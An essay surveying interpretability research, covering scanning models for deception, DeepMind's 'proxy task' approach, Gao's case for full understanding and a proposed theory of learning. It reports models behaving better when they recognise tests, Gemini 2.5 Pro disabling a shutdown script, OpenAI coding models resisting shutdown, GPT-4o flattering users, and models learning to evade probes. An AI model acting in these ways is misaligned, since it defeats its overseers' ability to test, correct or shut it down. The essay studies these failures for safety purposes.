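In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei (2025), who heads Anthropic, wants a way to find dangerous tendencies that no test has triggered. He hopes for something like a brain scan that would be very likely to reveal a tendency to deceive or seek power, as well as weaknesses that let users trick a model. A developer would scan a model, train it further to try to fix the problem, and scan it again. Amodei argues that talking to a model can't replace this, because a deceptive model's answers are as unreliable as a terrorist's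 answer when asked whether he is one.

Amodei strongly expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. The essay cites an exercise in which colleagues deliberately put a flaw into a model and several teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. It also reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

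The hope depends on dangerous tendencies leaving traces that researchers can find and read without knowing exactly what they are looking for. AuditBench tested something close to this, and its results were not encouraging, since the most successful tools worked from outside the model. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* disputes that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, a claim its author used to believe. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that the medical comparison suits their own approach better, since an MRI scan shows which areas of the brain are active but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

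Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field but could not point to a safety success. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people designed them and they behave deterministically. But when GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or solve it. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely for now on large teams trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability, because he expects such tests to become less reliable as the stakes rise.

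### Judging methods by results

An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closer to the success story Potts was looking for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes how the model's rate of misconduct on Anthropic's existing tests fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in its activity associated with being tested and subtracted it, and the rate then rose to about 8%.

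A forecaster who trusted the original tests would have expected no misconduct, so the internal measurement helped. It required little understanding of the model. The researchers got the direction by comparing the model's activity on a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better. The 8% is an uncertain estimate of conduct in real use, because the direction might also contain something related to misconduct. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but considers it an important possibility to check.

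The team cites cases like this to explain why it has stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now recommends choosing a "proxy task", a measurable problem in today's models that resembles a problem people expect to face in more powerful models. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, whether or not they involve the model's internals. A proxy task can also test understanding. For example, a researcher who thinks she knows why a model deceives can test her explanation by predicting which small change to the prompt will stop it.

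In one investigation, the DeepMind team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro maths problems and told it that asking for the next one would trigger its shutdown. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the prompt said that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. This is good evidence about Gemini, but the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally still resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

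The DeepMind team's experience with SAEs is its best evidence for working this way. The team spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activity more accurately with fewer active features, but learned little about whether SAEs were useful. It learned far more from practical tasks, including the harmful-request probes. But the pragmatic approach is less suited to forecasting rare behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggests that networks contain clear structure that drives their main behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Most successes so far concern the clear structure, and the team is willing to ignore the tail that worries Hendrycks and Hiscott, or merely limit the harm it can do.

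Judging research by such tasks may also lead researchers to neglect understanding. Work on a model's internals is slow and expensive, and a project that explains something important about a network may score worse than a simple prompt on the chosen measure. If only the measure counts, researchers will drop that project and may keep a tool that scores well but explains nothing. For example, a language model trained to describe another model's activity might give useful warnings while also describing thoughts that the activity doesn't contain.

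A task that directly tests predictions can reduce this problem, but choosing the task is hard when nobody knows what there is to discover. One commenter on the post similarly argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. As a compromise, they explore freely for about two weeks and then look for a result they can test.

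### The case for full understanding

Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the aim of understanding networks completely. Gao compares studying only a model's behaviour to debugging a program with print statements, which give a few clues at a time. Full understanding would be more like using a debugger, which shows what the program is doing and quickly exposes mistaken assumptions. Gao thinks this would help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is scheming or that it isn't. It should also reveal which changes to future models will make a safety method fail.

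Gao points to recent progress with models trained so that few of their connections are active. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model identifies the recipient of a gift, using a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao and colleagues can explain behaviours of similar complexity in the sparse models with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, they trained these models from scratch to be easy to interpret, so the result shows that simple circuits can exist but leaves open whether ordinary models contain them. Gao expects researchers to be able to extend the method to existing models.

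Gao argues that progress can be measured even without an exact definition of full understanding. A researcher can replace a feature's real activity with the activity that its written explanation predicts, and check how much worse the model performs. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so there is plenty of room for improvement. Such tests would also rule out some, though perhaps not all, of the rival explanations that enumeration studies found in tiny networks.

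The first commenter on the post thought full human understanding of a model was impossible. To be certain of any answer about the model, a person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it, and the whole network is far too detailed for that. Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might find a correct explanation for each kind of input but none that covers them all. The earlier results on circuits make this plausible, and it would be a serious problem for forecasting because a new kind of input might fall outside every explanation.

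Perhaps the best reason to keep trying, given in a further comment, is that knowing how bad behaviour arises might let developers correct its cause. If they instead use a probe to detect the behaviour and train the model until the probe stops reacting, the model may learn to behave badly in ways the probe doesn't detect. Correcting the cause would be very valuable even if it never improved an ordinary forecast, but developers would need to understand the model well enough to find it.

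### A physics of learning

Simon and colleagues want to explain how training works instead of taking apart one finished network. Their proposed theory, "learning mechanics", would use a network's architecture, data, objective and training rule to predict coarse statistics such as the loss. They want accurate predictions for typical cases and put less weight on guarantees for the worst case, so rare misconduct is largely outside the theory's scope. In the earlier discussion, Park had doubted that a theory like the physics of gases could work for neural networks, because such a theory averages over very many similar interactions and Park thought local details would matter too much.

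A coarse theory can help developers choose the learning rate, which sets how much a network's weights change at each training step. In the usual set-up, the best rate falls as the network's layers get wider, so a rate that suits a narrow model is too high for a wide one. Theorists worked out how to adjust the starting weights and the rate for each width so that the best setting stays nearly constant. Developers can therefore find that setting on a narrow model, which is cheaper to train, and use it for a wide one. The theory strictly applies only to infinitely wide layers, and it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

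Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and think each can help the other. Interpretability researchers often assume that concepts correspond to directions, that particular components carry out particular functions, that only a few features matter for any one input, and that complex computations consist of simpler ones. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold. It could also explain why circuits form, much as evolution explains why organs exist. Interpretability supplies specific discoveries for the theory to explain.

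Model "psychology", the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals, is a third level in this scheme, and learning mechanics is the level furthest from it. A coarse theory therefore doesn't necessarily tell us much about how a model behaves. For example, a statistic that summarises every weight in a network may give no information about whether the model lies.

Some sceptics point out that researchers have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers have only recently had so many regularities in large networks to explain. They accept that a complete theory of language models is a long way off, but the learning-rate result shows that a theory of one part can still be useful. Others ask why people should work on a theory if AI will soon understand itself. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is already useful and that people overseeing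 AI will need explanations they can follow. They also predict, without offering evidence, that breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI alone.

Their central premise, that simple laws can describe some averages over a complicated network, has support from the scaling laws and the shared training paths of image classifiers. But they also warn that most large-scale statistics follow no simple law, or appear to follow none until someone finds the right quantity to plot them against. So a forecaster can't assume that a new coarse measure, such as a rate of deception, will behave as regularly as the loss.
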